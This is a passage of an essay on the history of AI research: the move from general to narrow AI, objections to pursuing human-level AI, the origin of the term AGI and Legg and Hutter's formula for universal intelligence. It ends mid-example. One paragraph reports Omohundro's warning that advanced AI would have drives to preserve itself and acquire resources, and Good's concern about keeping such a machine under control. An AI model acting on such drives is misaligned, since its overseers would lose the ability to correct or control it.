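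Cohen did not think benchmarks would cure the field's weaknesses. He believed researchers ran few real experiments because they had no hypotheses about why their programs worked, and he expected benchmarks to produce mainly more demonstrations. But he admitted that common tests could give researchers shared standards and might prompt them to find out why a program did badly.

The survey's classifications were partly subjective, and nobody checked whether a second reader would agree with them. Cohen also sorted papers by method, without asking whether their authors wanted to build general or narrow systems. Koch and Peterson's much larger count has the same drawback. They searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for words related to five approaches to AI. Publications on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly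 flat. These figures show a change of method, but not how many people had given up on general intelligence.

### The case for narrow tasks

The researchers who chose narrow tasks had good reasons. Before benchmarks, people could make large claims from very small demonstrations. When Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early neural network, *Science* covered it under the title "Human Brains Replaced?" Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, called this kind of optimism the "fallacy of the first step", the belief that a program which handles a toy problem has started on the path to general intelligence. McCarthy himself asked for more rigorous evaluation in his 1984 presidential address to AAAI.

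The speech contests supplied some of that rigour. Supporters of rules and supporters of statistics had argued for years, and two rounds of testing did more to settle the dispute than the arguments had. Max Welling, another researcher interviewed in 2023, said solid benchmarking would be the key to progress and to "keeping us honest".

Eighteen AI researchers defended the newer style of work in *Strategic Directions in Artificial Intelligence* (Doyle, Dean et al.), written after a meeting at MIT in June 1996. They wrote that since about 1980, precise theory and careful experiments had overtaken speculative exploration, and large, realistic problems had replaced toy ones. They also credited much of the field's progress to studying vision, planning, learning and other abilities separately.

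A practical argument supports this division. Suppose a robot sent to fetch a cup comes back with nothing. It may have misheard the request, failed to recognise the cup, planned a bad route or dropped the cup on the way. A team that has tested each ability separately is much more likely to find the fault. Building the rest of the robot will also not help much if no program can recognise a cup reliably.

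Researchers had also tried general methods before they turned to expert systems. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Leake (2001) lists the generality of those early methods as one obstacle to their wider use, so the word "abandoned" seems unfair.

Specialised programs also gave sponsors practical returns on their funding. By 1996, AT&T was using AI programs to process orders worth billions of dollars. The US Department of Defense judged that one program that scheduled flights in the 1991 Gulf War had more than repaid all the department's previous investment in AI.

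A general-purpose robot was much harder to justify to sponsors than a speech recogniser, which had an obvious use. Shakey, the robot that Nilsson had worked on, could plan its own actions, but it did none of its many possible jobs well enough to be worth buying. DARPA stopped funding it in the early 1970s, which Nilsson's history covers under the heading "Shakey Runs into Funding Troubles".

This defence is weaker on what happens after researchers solve the separate parts. The most successful applied projects covered a narrow subject, had a single objective and ran in a stable setting where the same problem recurred. Those conditions made a program useful, but also hard to reuse. A team could not easily use the knowledge in another project's vision program to improve its own speech program, because each team had fitted its program to its own users, data and equipment. Doyle and colleagues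 acknowledged that bodies of knowledge written for different subjects did not fit together smoothly, and that most of them relied on common sense they did not include.

### General systems that researchers kept building

Doyle and colleagues also reported that much research was trying to "put the pieces back together", and gave Soar as an example of a complete cognitive architecture. Their long-term goals included robots that could clean, cook, shop, answer the telephone and bargain with other agents. But listing goals is easy, and they had reason to sound ambitious because they were presenting the field to other computer scientists. They also wrote that most people in AI now saw their techniques as components of larger computer systems, which is close to Nilsson's complaint.

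Soar and ACT-R are better evidence, because people built them and worked on them for decades. ACT-R is a cognitive architecture that the psychologist John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon. It keeps facts in one memory and rules in another. To add 3 and 4, for instance, one rule may retrieve the relevant fact, and another then uses it to give the answer. ACT-R also predicts how long each step takes, so researchers can compare it with people doing the same task. It applies the same mechanisms to many kinds of thinking, but researchers generally write a separate model for each task, and the main purpose is to explain human thought. ACT-R research was not a retreat to commercial tools, though the people doing it were not necessarily trying to build a machine that could do most human jobs.

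Other members of the 1996 panel, like Nilsson, proposed general systems. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft wanted systems that would make decisions about varied, complex tasks for long periods in changing surroundings. When they had nothing urgent to do, they would plan, practise and learn. Under the heading "Think Big", Tom Mitchell proposed programs that would read the web and turn it into the world's largest knowledge base. These proposals show that prominent researchers were still interested in general systems. They also show how much remained undone, since Selman had asked the panel for unsolved problems.

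In 2003 DARPA, which had done much to promote narrow tests, began a broader programme called Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL). The research institute SRI International led its largest project, CALO, which involved several hundred researchers. CALO was supposed to help an office worker organise email, arrange meetings and prepare documents, and to improve by learning from its user. The company that created Siri, later Apple's voice assistant, grew out of this work. CALO dealt only with office work, but it had to combine abilities that researchers usually studied separately.

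At Stanford, Andrew Ng and colleagues started the STAIR (Stanford AI Robot) project in the mid-2000s. They wanted a single robot that could fetch things, tidy a room and unload a dishwasher. In one demonstration, someone asked it aloud for a stapler, and it drove to another room, found one and brought it back. This fell far short of handling a year of unforeseen errands, but STAIR was recognisably the kind of robot that Nilsson had asked for in 1996. The project was under way at Nilsson's own university when he told a Stanford audience in 2008 that little work was being done towards human-level AI. His history, published soon afterwards, does have a section on "Broadly Applicable Systems".

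Brachman, who had complained about toy problems in 1990, went on to direct the DARPA office that launched PAL and became president of AAAI. He called for the reintegration of AI in his presidential address. In *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, Brachman (2006) argued that components that are not intelligent by themselves can produce intelligent behaviour together. He wanted the field to return to its original mission, and some large projects made him optimistic.

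Other senior figures held similar views. Bobrow (2005), in *AAAI*, called getting components to work together in larger systems the most important challenge in AI. Mackworth (2005), in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, thought architecture and integration were central issues because the field now had a comprehensive set of tools. Sloman (2006), in *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, was less optimistic. He thought that when extravagant predictions failed, researchers had repeatedly blamed their tools and switched to new ones, which split the field into factions that knew little about each other's work.

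Brachman's address supports the critics' description of everyday research, since he would not have needed to call for reintegration if the pieces had already been together. But it undermines their stronger claim that the field had abandoned its aim, because the field's own president was promoting that aim.

### Abandoned or outnumbered?

Some funders can fairly be said to have abandoned AI's original goal. DARPA had once given leading researchers money with few conditions, but by the late 1980s it was choosing the tasks for some of them and paying for accuracy. The same may be true of many researchers who started out with general ambitions and made their careers in speech recognition or data analysis. But the field as a whole did not abandon the goal. Work on Soar and ACT-R continued throughout the period the complaint covers, and CALO and STAIR began in the middle of it.

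"Outnumbered" fits the evidence better, although it rests on testimony and what is known about incentives, because neither large survey of papers sorted them by aim. The word is also a little too mild, because researchers who worked on general systems had to compete for money and conference places under rules that gave almost no credit for breadth. By 2008, some of them had started separate conferences on artificial general intelligence.

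They had also been in a minority before. By Newell's dates, general competence had been a leading concern for only about ten years. The critics were right that narrow work dominated when they wrote, but it had also dominated for most of the field's history.

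## Should human-level intelligence be the goal at all?

The shortage of work on general intelligence matters only if general intelligence was worth pursuing. The four critics mostly took this for granted, but others have disputed it, for reasons that are easily confused. Some say the goal is incoherent, because nobody can say what a generally intelligent machine would be. Others say it is unwise, because such a machine would do harm or too little good. A further objection is that the goal distracts researchers from better work, which could be true even if nobody builds the machine. These objections need different answers. For example, a precise definition would answer the charge of incoherence, but not the concern that the machine would take people's jobs.

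### Why imitation makes a poor experiment

In 1995, the year of Nilsson's *Eye on the Prize*, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford urged researchers at one of the field's main conferences to give up on Turing's test. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, they argued that the imitation game is a badly designed experiment. A machine passes when the judge finds no difference between it and a person, but psychology students learn early never to design an experiment to detect nothing. The judge may find no difference because there is none, or because he or she asked the wrong questions. The rules also do not say how clever the judge must be.

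Judges' ideas of what sounds human also change. In the Loebner competition, a contest modelled on Turing's test, judges recognized many programs as machines because the programs sounded like Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that some people had once found quite human. Some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed paragraphs.

The game cannot measure partial progress either. A contestant who is convincing 90 per cent of the time will almost always lose, because the judge can focus on the other 10 per cent. The game also rewards trickery, and Hayes and Ford concluded that it calls for "an artificial con artist". The program that won the Loebner competition, for example, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human speed.

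These are good objections to the test, but they hardly affect the four critics' position. McCarthy thought an intelligent machine might fail the imitation game, and Nilsson's employment test counts partial progress and doesn't require a machine to pass for human. Hayes and Ford did not object to thinking machines either. They wrote that they could "happily share" Turing's ultimate aim, which they took to be removing the difference between thinking people and unthinking machines.

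### Birds and aeroplanes

Hayes and Ford had a separate objection to human-level intelligence as a goal. Human cognition is "not in short supply", they wrote, and people already have proven ways of making more humans. They wanted machines that would amplify human thinking, much as hydraulic power amplifies muscle.

Hayes and Ford also defended expert systems against the charge of brittleness, arguing that hardly anyone would criticise most other machines for doing only their intended task. They looked forward to owning several "useful idiot savants", for mowing the lawn, preparing tax returns and so on. They thought researchers who studied one mental ability, such as vision, almost had to give up Turing's test as their ultimate goal. "The harm is done when this is perceived as abandoning AI," they added, which comes close to answering the critics' charge directly.

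Their defence of brittle programs is too generous, because such programs can fail at the tasks they were built for. MYCIN was designed to help treat bacterial infections, yet its advice on cholera, a bacterial infection, was dangerous. Similarly, a robot lawnmower needs to stop for a hedgehog, even though it doesn't need to do unrelated tasks such as preparing a tax return.

Hayes and Ford's best-known argument compares AI with flight. For centuries, people who wanted to fly copied birds, putting beaks on their machines and trying to make wings that flapped, an idea that still appeared in a 1911 textbook on aeroplane design. This was reasonable while nobody knew which features of a bird mattered. The Wright brothers succeeded by solving the problems of lift, stability, steering and power-to-weight ratio one at a time. Experiments with artificial wings then produced the theory of the aerofoil,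 which explained how a gull's wing works. Aeroplanes can now fly at three times the speed of sound, but Hayes and Ford doubted that one would ever be able to land on a branch as a bird does.

The comparison is a strong argument against copying people, which McCarthy also thought unnecessary, but a much weaker one against the critics' goal. The Wright brothers did without feathers but still aimed to fly. They also combined their separate solutions in one aircraft, a step the critics complained AI was neglecting.

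The comparison also has a difficulty for the critics, because anyone can see whether an aeroplane has left the ground, but intelligence has no equally plain sign. That is partly why Turing and Nilsson measured machines against people.

### Nilsson's two replies

In his history of the field, Nilsson cites a 1998 article by Hayes and Ford for the objection to the goal of human-level intelligence, and he gives two replies. He argued first that however many people there are, employers will want AI systems that cost less than human workers, which will sustain a "strong and irresistible urge" to build them. He also argued that people who want to understand the brain will keep building computational models of its many functions.

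The economic reply does answer the remark about short supply, because a city of millions may still have nobody who will sit with a sick patient at three in the morning for a price the family can afford. But Nilsson was predicting what people would do, and an urge to build something doesn't justify building it. The urge also leads to general machines mainly where nobody can list the tasks in advance, since an employer who wants cheaper proofreading can buy a proofreading program.

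The reply has proved to be a good prediction. Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and does better than people at most work that has economic value, which is close to what Nilsson had in mind.

The scientific reply is weaker. Psychologists can learn a great deal from a model of how people recognise faces, even if the model can't do anyone's job. This justifies building many models of particular abilities, which Hayes and Ford did not object to. But they denied that building a replica of a person was a sensible way to understand one, and the history of the aerofoil supports them.

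### The Turing trap

Nilsson acknowledged that people whose jobs went to machines would have to find other work or risk being jobless, and that society would need to give everyone a just share of the wealth. He cited the economist Robin Hanson, who compared machines to a rising sea that might eventually cover every task people do for pay. Hanson thought that wages could fall below what most people need to live on, but that a small part of the new wealth would keep everyone comfortable.

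Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, doubted that people could count on receiving it. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) quotes Nilsson's statement that human-level AI would make it possible to automate most paid tasks, and treats that prospect as a danger as well as an opportunity.

His argument starts from who owns knowledge. Suppose only one technician knows how to keep a company's old factory machines running. The company cannot buy that knowledge outright because it is in the technician's head, so the technician can ask for good pay and some say in how the factory is run. Then a program learns to direct the repairs. The company can own the program, copy it and move it to another factory, so the technician loses both income and influence.

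If this happens in most jobs, most people will depend on payments from whoever controls the machines. A government could make those payments generous, but the recipients would have little bargaining power if someone later decided to cut them. Wealth also tends to bring political power, so the recipients would find the arrangement very hard to change. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing trap and cites free trade as a precedent. Economists had proposed compensating the workers it harmed, but the winners gained power and did not follow through.

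He contrasts automation, which replaces workers, with augmentation, which lets them do more. An employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. By his figures, median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, largely because of augmentation. He wants to remove incentives that favour replacing people, without slowing technology down. In 2021, for instance, the top US federal tax rate was 37 per cent on income from labour and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

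Brynjolfsson also argues that copying people limits what machines can achieve. In his thought experiment, the mythical inventor Daedalus automates every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks get leisure and unlimited clay pots, but they still treat illness by chanting. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, which automating the existing jobs would not have produced. This is a good argument against automating a fixed list of jobs, but not against building the educable machine Nilsson wanted, which could learn tasks outside that list. Brynjolfsson himself accepts that human-like intelligence excels in unusual circumstances, where specialised technologies fail.

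### When automation helps other workers

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply that automating one worker's skill can give work to many others. London taxi drivers typically studied for three to four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps now do that part of the job, and taxi drivers' wages have fallen, but almost anyone with a car can offer a similar service.

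Invented numbers can illustrate their model. A job has two halves, and only skilled workers can do the first half well. In two hours, a skilled worker does both halves, produces $100 of output and may earn up to $100. Two unskilled workers earn $80 each elsewhere in the same time. A program then takes over the first half. Each of the three can now spend both hours on the second half and produce $160 of output, after some loss from splitting the job. The program costs $64 per worker, which leaves $96 that each worker can earn if firms compete for workers. The skilled worker loses up to $4, the other two gain $16 each, and total pay rises from at most $260 to $288.

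If there are no unskilled workers to bring in, using the program would only cut the skilled worker's pay, from as much as $100 to $96. The firm would not gain from using it, but the threat of using it could still weaken the skilled worker's position. Agrawal and colleagues recognise this as a case of the Turing trap.

The model is a good reply to the claim that automation in itself harms workers, but it assumes that the program never learns the second half of the job, which leaves people something to do. A machine that passed Nilsson's employment test would do both halves, and the unskilled workers would have no work to move into. The bargaining argument is therefore much stronger against full human-level AI than against the partial automation that comes before it.

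Replacing workers is also different from building general machines. Agrawal and colleagues describe a very narrow machine, Almon Strowger's nineteenth-century automatic telephone switch, which nearly eliminated a job that had once employed more than 200,000 Americans. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), a Brookings Institution interview with the economist Anton Korinek, Brynjolfsson praised software that advises call-centre workers while they talk to customers, and said the least experienced workers benefited most. A company could use a general language model in the same way, or use it to replace the workers. Brynjolfsson grants that most technologies do some assisting and some replacing, and that much depends on how people use them.

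Some people think the goal is unwise because such machines could be dangerous. Nilsson quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines. Good said it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Nilsson also took seriously the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's warning that such systems would have drives to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro wanted to build human values into them from the beginning. Nilsson pointed out that people would first have to agree on what those values are, and that disagreements about them often lead to wars.

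The case for building such a machine therefore cannot rest on its usefulness alone, though none of this shows that nobody should build one. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that research programmes and funding agencies should explain why general intelligence is valuable, and seriously consider that it may not be. The demand is fair, and the four critics made little effort to meet it.

### The north-star objection

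*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes the most detailed recent case that the goal distracts researchers. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and fourteen colleagues from universities, companies and nonprofits object to AGI as the single goal guiding the whole field. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

One trap in making AGI the goal is an illusion of agreement, since two people can both support "AGI" and want quite different things. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do, but according to press reports from December 2024, the company had agreed with Microsoft that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The vagueness also harms science, because researchers who have not said what they are testing can interpret almost any result as progress. Definitions that look purely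 technical can also conceal choices about which abilities people ought to value.

The obvious answer is to define the goal better. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Brynjolfsson is a co-author, even though he worries about where the goal leads. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) concludes that researchers' definitions narrow the possible meanings without removing the ambiguity. That narrowing is enough to rebut the charge that the goal is meaningless, but people still need to say which definition they are using.

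Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that a careful account of AGI might avoid some of the traps, but they argue that the word has so much cultural significance that even careful use encourages hype. This is a reason to be wary of the term, but a much weaker reason to avoid the goal. Nilsson's office robot and McCarthy's puzzle variations were specific challenges, and neither man needed the word AGI to state them.

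Another trap, which they call generality debt, is relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions that somebody will eventually have to make. If a hospital buys a general assistant without deciding whether it will book appointments, summarise records or advise on doses, nobody can test it properly, and staff may discover its weaknesses only after it is in use with patients. The critics can reply, as McCarthy would have, that a general system is useful precisely because some situations cannot be specified in advance. That is only a partial answer, because the hospital can still specify which kinds of decision the assistant may make, and test those.

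The two remaining traps concern how the field chooses its goals. Researchers may adopt a goal because of luck or financial incentives, and may exclude the people and disciplines it affects. The cost of computing worsens this exclusion, since few universities can afford to compete with large companies. The paper cites the pursuit of top benchmark scores as an example of misplaced incentives, which had also pushed researchers away from general systems. It also points to the decades in which the field neglected deep learning while industry committed heavily to expert systems. Critics of narrow AI and critics of AGI therefore partly share a complaint about incentives.

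Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field pursue more goals, make them more specific, and involve more people in choosing them. In 2005, an argument for more variety would have supported Nilsson and McCarthy, because general systems were being neglected. Today it counts against devoting most of the field's computing power to AGI, but not against pursuing AGI as one goal among several. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not reject unifying goals in principle, and they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings if the field wants one. Few people would object to that goal, but it is even less specific than AGI.

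### Are people generally intelligent?

A public argument between leading researchers has revived the charge of incoherence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence is not general, so a goal modelled on it cannot be general either. They say that people seem general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, plays poorly by the standard of an ordinary computer.

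Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already objected to LeCun's view in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every environment a computer could represent. He called brains "extremely general" because they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

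They are right about the fraction, but the critics never asked for a machine that could solve all possible problems. Nilsson asked for one that could do the jobs people do. Carlsen's weakness against computers also concerns how well he plays chess, not how many things he can learn.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best at every problem. A program that extends patterns will do well with 2, 4, 6, 8, but badly with a sequence that breaks its pattern at the next step. The program's advantage disappears when its results are averaged over every possible sequence. But human jobs have a great deal of structure in common, unlike a random sample of all possible problems, and a single system can exploit that structure.

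Their practical argument is better. They say that when resources are limited, a system built for one task will usually beat one built for many. Their main example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, and they conclude that such a system should not also have to do unrelated tasks like folding laundry. This is a good reason to keep building specialized systems, but it does not show that every task deserves one, or that anyone can build one in time for an unforeseen problem.

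They propose replacing AGI with a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They leave open what counts as useful, and would measure the system by how quickly it learns. They give up the word "general" but ask for more than the four critics did. Nilsson wanted a machine that could be taught any human job and do it acceptably, whereas this system would have to do it better than anyone.

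## The case for and against a separate field of AGI

A researcher can think general intelligence is worth pursuing and still see no need for a separate field. Nilsson and McCarthy wanted their colleagues to return to the old goal, and mostly argued for this within the existing field, in its magazine and at its meetings. In the 2000s another group organised its own workshop and conferences, produced a book, and gave the subject a new name, artificial general intelligence.

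### Where the name came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase before the group formed, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), where he warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could start an arms race too fast for governments to control. He wrote the paper for a Foresight conference on molecular nanotechnology, so probably few AI researchers saw it. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain. His examples ranged from running a mine to planning a battle, which makes his definition quite close to the employment test Nilsson proposed eight years later.

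The name came up again around 2002, apparently independently. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that their working title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". But Peter Voss, who contributed a chapter, told an Intel podcast that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the name together. Voss was already using the phrase in *Essentials of general intelligence* in August 2002 (Voss, 2002), when the planned book had it as a subtitle, after "Real AI".

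Goertzel avoided "strong AI", the term preferred by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, because it implied that existing systems were weak and because Searle had already given it a different meaning in philosophy. Calling existing systems weak seemed needlessly insulting when Deep Blue was such a strong chess player. "General intelligence" also recalled the *g* factor, psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

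Goertzel admitted that "general" was a problematic word, because no real system will ever be totally general. Goldfeder and colleagues made much the same point against AGI in 2026. Goertzel still considered the word useful because some systems can be more general than others.

Goertzel and Pennachin's book was published in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. Its abstract opens with Minsky's complaint that "only a small community" had concentrated on general intelligence. In the preface, Goertzel and Pennachin wrote that this work had never had a name, and that it differed from ordinary AI research in aiming to engineer general intelligence "in the short term". Nilsson, by contrast, had thought that goal might be fifty or more years away.

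The first chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, describes the vast majority of the field as "narrow AI", with examples including chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem-proving. By that standard, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems and was the most finished program at Dartmouth in 1956, was also narrow AI.

### From workshop to conferences

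Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* (2006) to the proceedings dates the group's first meeting, a workshop in Washington, DC, to 20 and 21 May 2006. Pei Wang, the co-editor, is a computer scientist at Temple University. Goertzel organised the workshop with Bruce Klein, who ran a small nonprofit for AGI research. They invited academic and industry researchers, including Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis and Sam Adams of IBM, as well as futurists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already writing about how to make very advanced AI friendly to people.

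Goertzel (2007) thought this was probably the first large "collision" between academic AI researchers and radical futurists. He was surprised at how small the gap between them was. He wrote that many of the academics were more interested in general and superhuman AI than they liked to admit in academic settings. A conference series began in 2008.

The symposia on human-level AI differed mainly in being held at mainstream conferences, where their organisers were trying to widen the interests of the people already there. Goertzel was glad of them, since he remembered nothing of the kind five years earlier. He guessed that at an AI conference of 2,000 people, at least 50 now wanted to talk about human-level general intelligence, and he called this progress.

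He disliked the phrase "human-level", though. He thought it set the goal too low, because people are not very intelligent compared with all possible minds. He also found it ambiguous. The meaning of "human-like" is fairly clear, but it is much less clear what level a radically non-human intelligence has reached. A machine might design a bridge overnight but be unable to tell when someone is joking, and there is no agreed way to combine an ability above the human level and one below it into a single level.

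The groups still overlapped a good deal. At an AAAI symposium in 2006, Wang urged the field to turn from specific problems to general-purpose systems in his paper *Artificial Intelligence: What it is, and what it should be*. John Laird, a co-creator of Soar, helped organise two workshops on how to evaluate human-level AI in 2008 and 2009, and AGI researchers later built on them.

### The argument for separation

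Supporters of a separate field argue that generality is distinct from skill at particular tasks, so researchers who only improve particular skills will not get it as a by-product. Existing conferences and journals do not reward work on generality itself, so people who want general intelligence need somewhere else to publish and compare their work.

Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* states the first claim in a strong form. It describes one view in which intelligence is a ladder, and human-level AI is higher up the same ladder that ordinary AI research is climbing. But many AGI researchers, Wang writes, believe that general-purpose and special-purpose systems differ in kind, so conventional AI has been moving in the wrong direction and would not reach human-level AI however far it went. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* to a 2012 volume on AGI describes the aim as a general-purpose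 capability that includes generalising to "fundamentally new areas".

A difference in kind is difficult to reconcile with Goertzel's view that systems can be more or less general. But the argument doesn't need one. It needs only that range and skill can vary separately, as they did in chess programs. The programs' ratings rose over decades, but no one could have told from the ratings alone whether the programs had become more general.

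In support of the second premise, Wang argues that researchers usually study each mental function alone and make whatever assumptions are convenient for that function. For example, a household robot might combine three good programs. Its planner assumes that nothing moves while it is planning, its vision program assumes that somebody has listed every object it may encounter, and its learning program assumes that training ends before work begins. These assumptions were reasonable in the laboratory, but all three are false in a kitchen with a toddler and a new blender, and the team can't fix this just by passing messages between the programs.

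Wang gives machine learning as a real case. Researchers commonly define learning as using one algorithm to produce another, which then solves the problem. He grants that this definition is exact, simple and productive, but thinks it covers only part of how people learn, because human learning is closely connected with other kinds of thinking. He also quotes a history of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which concluded that connecting components is "more crucial" than developing them. This is good evidence that integration is hard, but weaker evidence that AGI cannot be a by-product of narrow AI research, since a single component might turn out to do many jobs.

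The incentives of the benchmark era strongly support the third premise, about rewards. Wang goes further, saying that "general-purpose intelligence" and "thinking machine" were long taboo and that colleagues judged them unserious or even pseudoscientific. By the late 2000s, his online overview *Artificial General Intelligence* called such topics "less taboo", though still far from popular.

"Taboo" is too strong a word for the limits on what people could say. AI Magazine published Nilsson's articles and a special issue on human-level intelligence, and Brachman called for reintegration as president of AAAI. The word better describes the effect on careers. An editor can easily give one issue to an unfashionable subject, but a young researcher needs several papers accepted at the main conferences, year after year.

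Even if all three premises are true, a new field may do no better than the old one. It can invite papers about general systems, but its referees also need a way to decide which of two competing systems is more general.

### What the new field lacked

AGI still has several competing definitions. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) described a Google DeepMind paper as only the latest in a string of attempts to measure intelligence more rigorously.

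Wang accepts the fact but denies that it is fatal. He points out that physics, chemistry and biology acquired their boundaries gradually, not from a definition settled in advance. He also distinguishes a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, from a working definition, which states what a particular researcher is trying to build. The dictionary definition of AI is whatever AI researchers do. Wang thinks everyone in the field has a working definition, even those who consider the discussion a waste of time, because their choice of problems and tests reveals it.

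Wang judges working definitions by four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set for defining probability. A definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for research, and simple. One popular definition of AI is getting computers to do what only human minds can do. It is simple but self-defeating, because a task stops qualifying as soon as a computer does it. Wang also questions why the jobs in Nilsson's employment test should require intelligence when other problems do not. He proposes defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Roughly, a system is intelligent to the extent that it copes with having too little information, time or computing power to work everything out.

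This is a good reply to anyone who says that research must wait for a definition, but it gives much less support to the idea of a single new field. Wang sorts existing definitions by what a machine is supposed to share with people: the structure of the brain, outward behaviour, the ability to solve hard problems, separate functions such as planning and learning, or some general principle of rational behaviour. He denies that these all lead to the same goal. He compares them to views of Mount Lu in a poem by Su Shi, where the mountain looks like a range from one direction and a cliff from another. A machine built to fit one definition may not fit the others, so he concludes that these are different research fields that share a name for historical reasons. If that is true of AI, it is probably also true of AGI, and leaving the mainstream would not by itself have given AGI researchers a common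 goal.

The field was also slow to accumulate results. In a 2012 article on mapping AGI, Adams, Goertzel and ten other members of the field wrote that there were nearly as many AGI architectures as researchers. Almost every project that gave its system a robotic or simulated body had done so in its own incompatible way, and other teams usually could not repeat the work. Adams and colleagues called the lack of a common framework the greatest impediment to progress, ahead of the many technical problems.

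DARPA's speech contests had solved a similar problem in speech recognition, but they made everyone work on a narrow task. The AGI researchers knew of this dilemma. Some leagues of RoboCup, the robot football competition, give every team the same robot so that only the software differs, which makes the comparison fair. But Adams and colleagues judged football too narrow to test general intelligence.

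Another weakness was the field's association with the "technological singularity", the idea that machines able to improve themselves would accelerate progress beyond anything people could predict or understand. A cautious professor might well have advised a student to avoid the field because of it. Gubrud had already discussed the idea in his paper, and Goertzel deliberately brought people interested in it into the 2006 workshop.

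However, speculation about where a technology might lead is not evidence that the technical work is bad, and some of the forecasts were good. In 2007 Goertzel expected a renaissance of AGI research within 5 to 15 years, and thought that one exciting announcement would make the field grow very quickly. That period ran from 2012, when AlexNet won its competition, to 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was less accurate about his own part of the field, since neither AlexNet nor ChatGPT came out of the AGI conferences.

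Wang is sceptical of the grander predictions. He argues that the idea of superintelligence depends on the definition of intelligence. Machines may go far beyond people if intelligence is measured by how many problems a system can solve. If it consists of following certain principles, a machine that people built on those principles might be more powerful than they are but would remain comprehensible to them. The claim about comprehensibility needs more argument, because a programmer can understand every rule of a chess program and still not know why it made a particular move.

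Isolation was potentially more harmful. People who believe that conventional AI is heading the wrong way have little reason to follow its results closely, and Wang describes the approaches in AGI as generally more unorthodox. Yet the neural networks behind today's most general systems came mainly from mainstream machine learning. Not all AGI researchers were so insular, however. Adams and colleagues listed deep learning among the approaches to AGI in the spring of 2012, some months before AlexNet's victory. Legg went on to co-found DeepMind, which, like OpenAI later, pursued the AGI researchers' goal largely with mainstream methods.

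### A formula for general intelligence

Legg also helped produce the most exact definition to come from this group. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) distilled ten definitions by psychologists into the statement that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that statement mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. The guess is the action, the coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player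 should notice after a while and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test can be described this way, including ones where the agent has to find out for itself what earns the reward.

The agent's score in an environment, *V*, is its expected total reward there. Legg and Hutter consider only environments where the total cannot exceed 1, so the dollar prizes would have to be scaled down.

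The scores then have to be combined, and a plain average will not work because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They measure the complexity of an environment by *K*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a small *K*, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string has a large *K*, because there is usually no shorter way to produce it than to write it out. Each extra bit halves the weight. The agent's universal intelligence, written Υ, is

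Υ = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × *V*

where the sum runs over all the environments that a computer could represent and whose total reward stays within the limit.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that prefers simple explanations tends to do well in simple environments, and the weights count this in its favour.

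A toy version with three environments, whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, shows how the sum works. The specialist scores 1 in the third environment and 0 in the others. The generalist scores 0.5 in all three.

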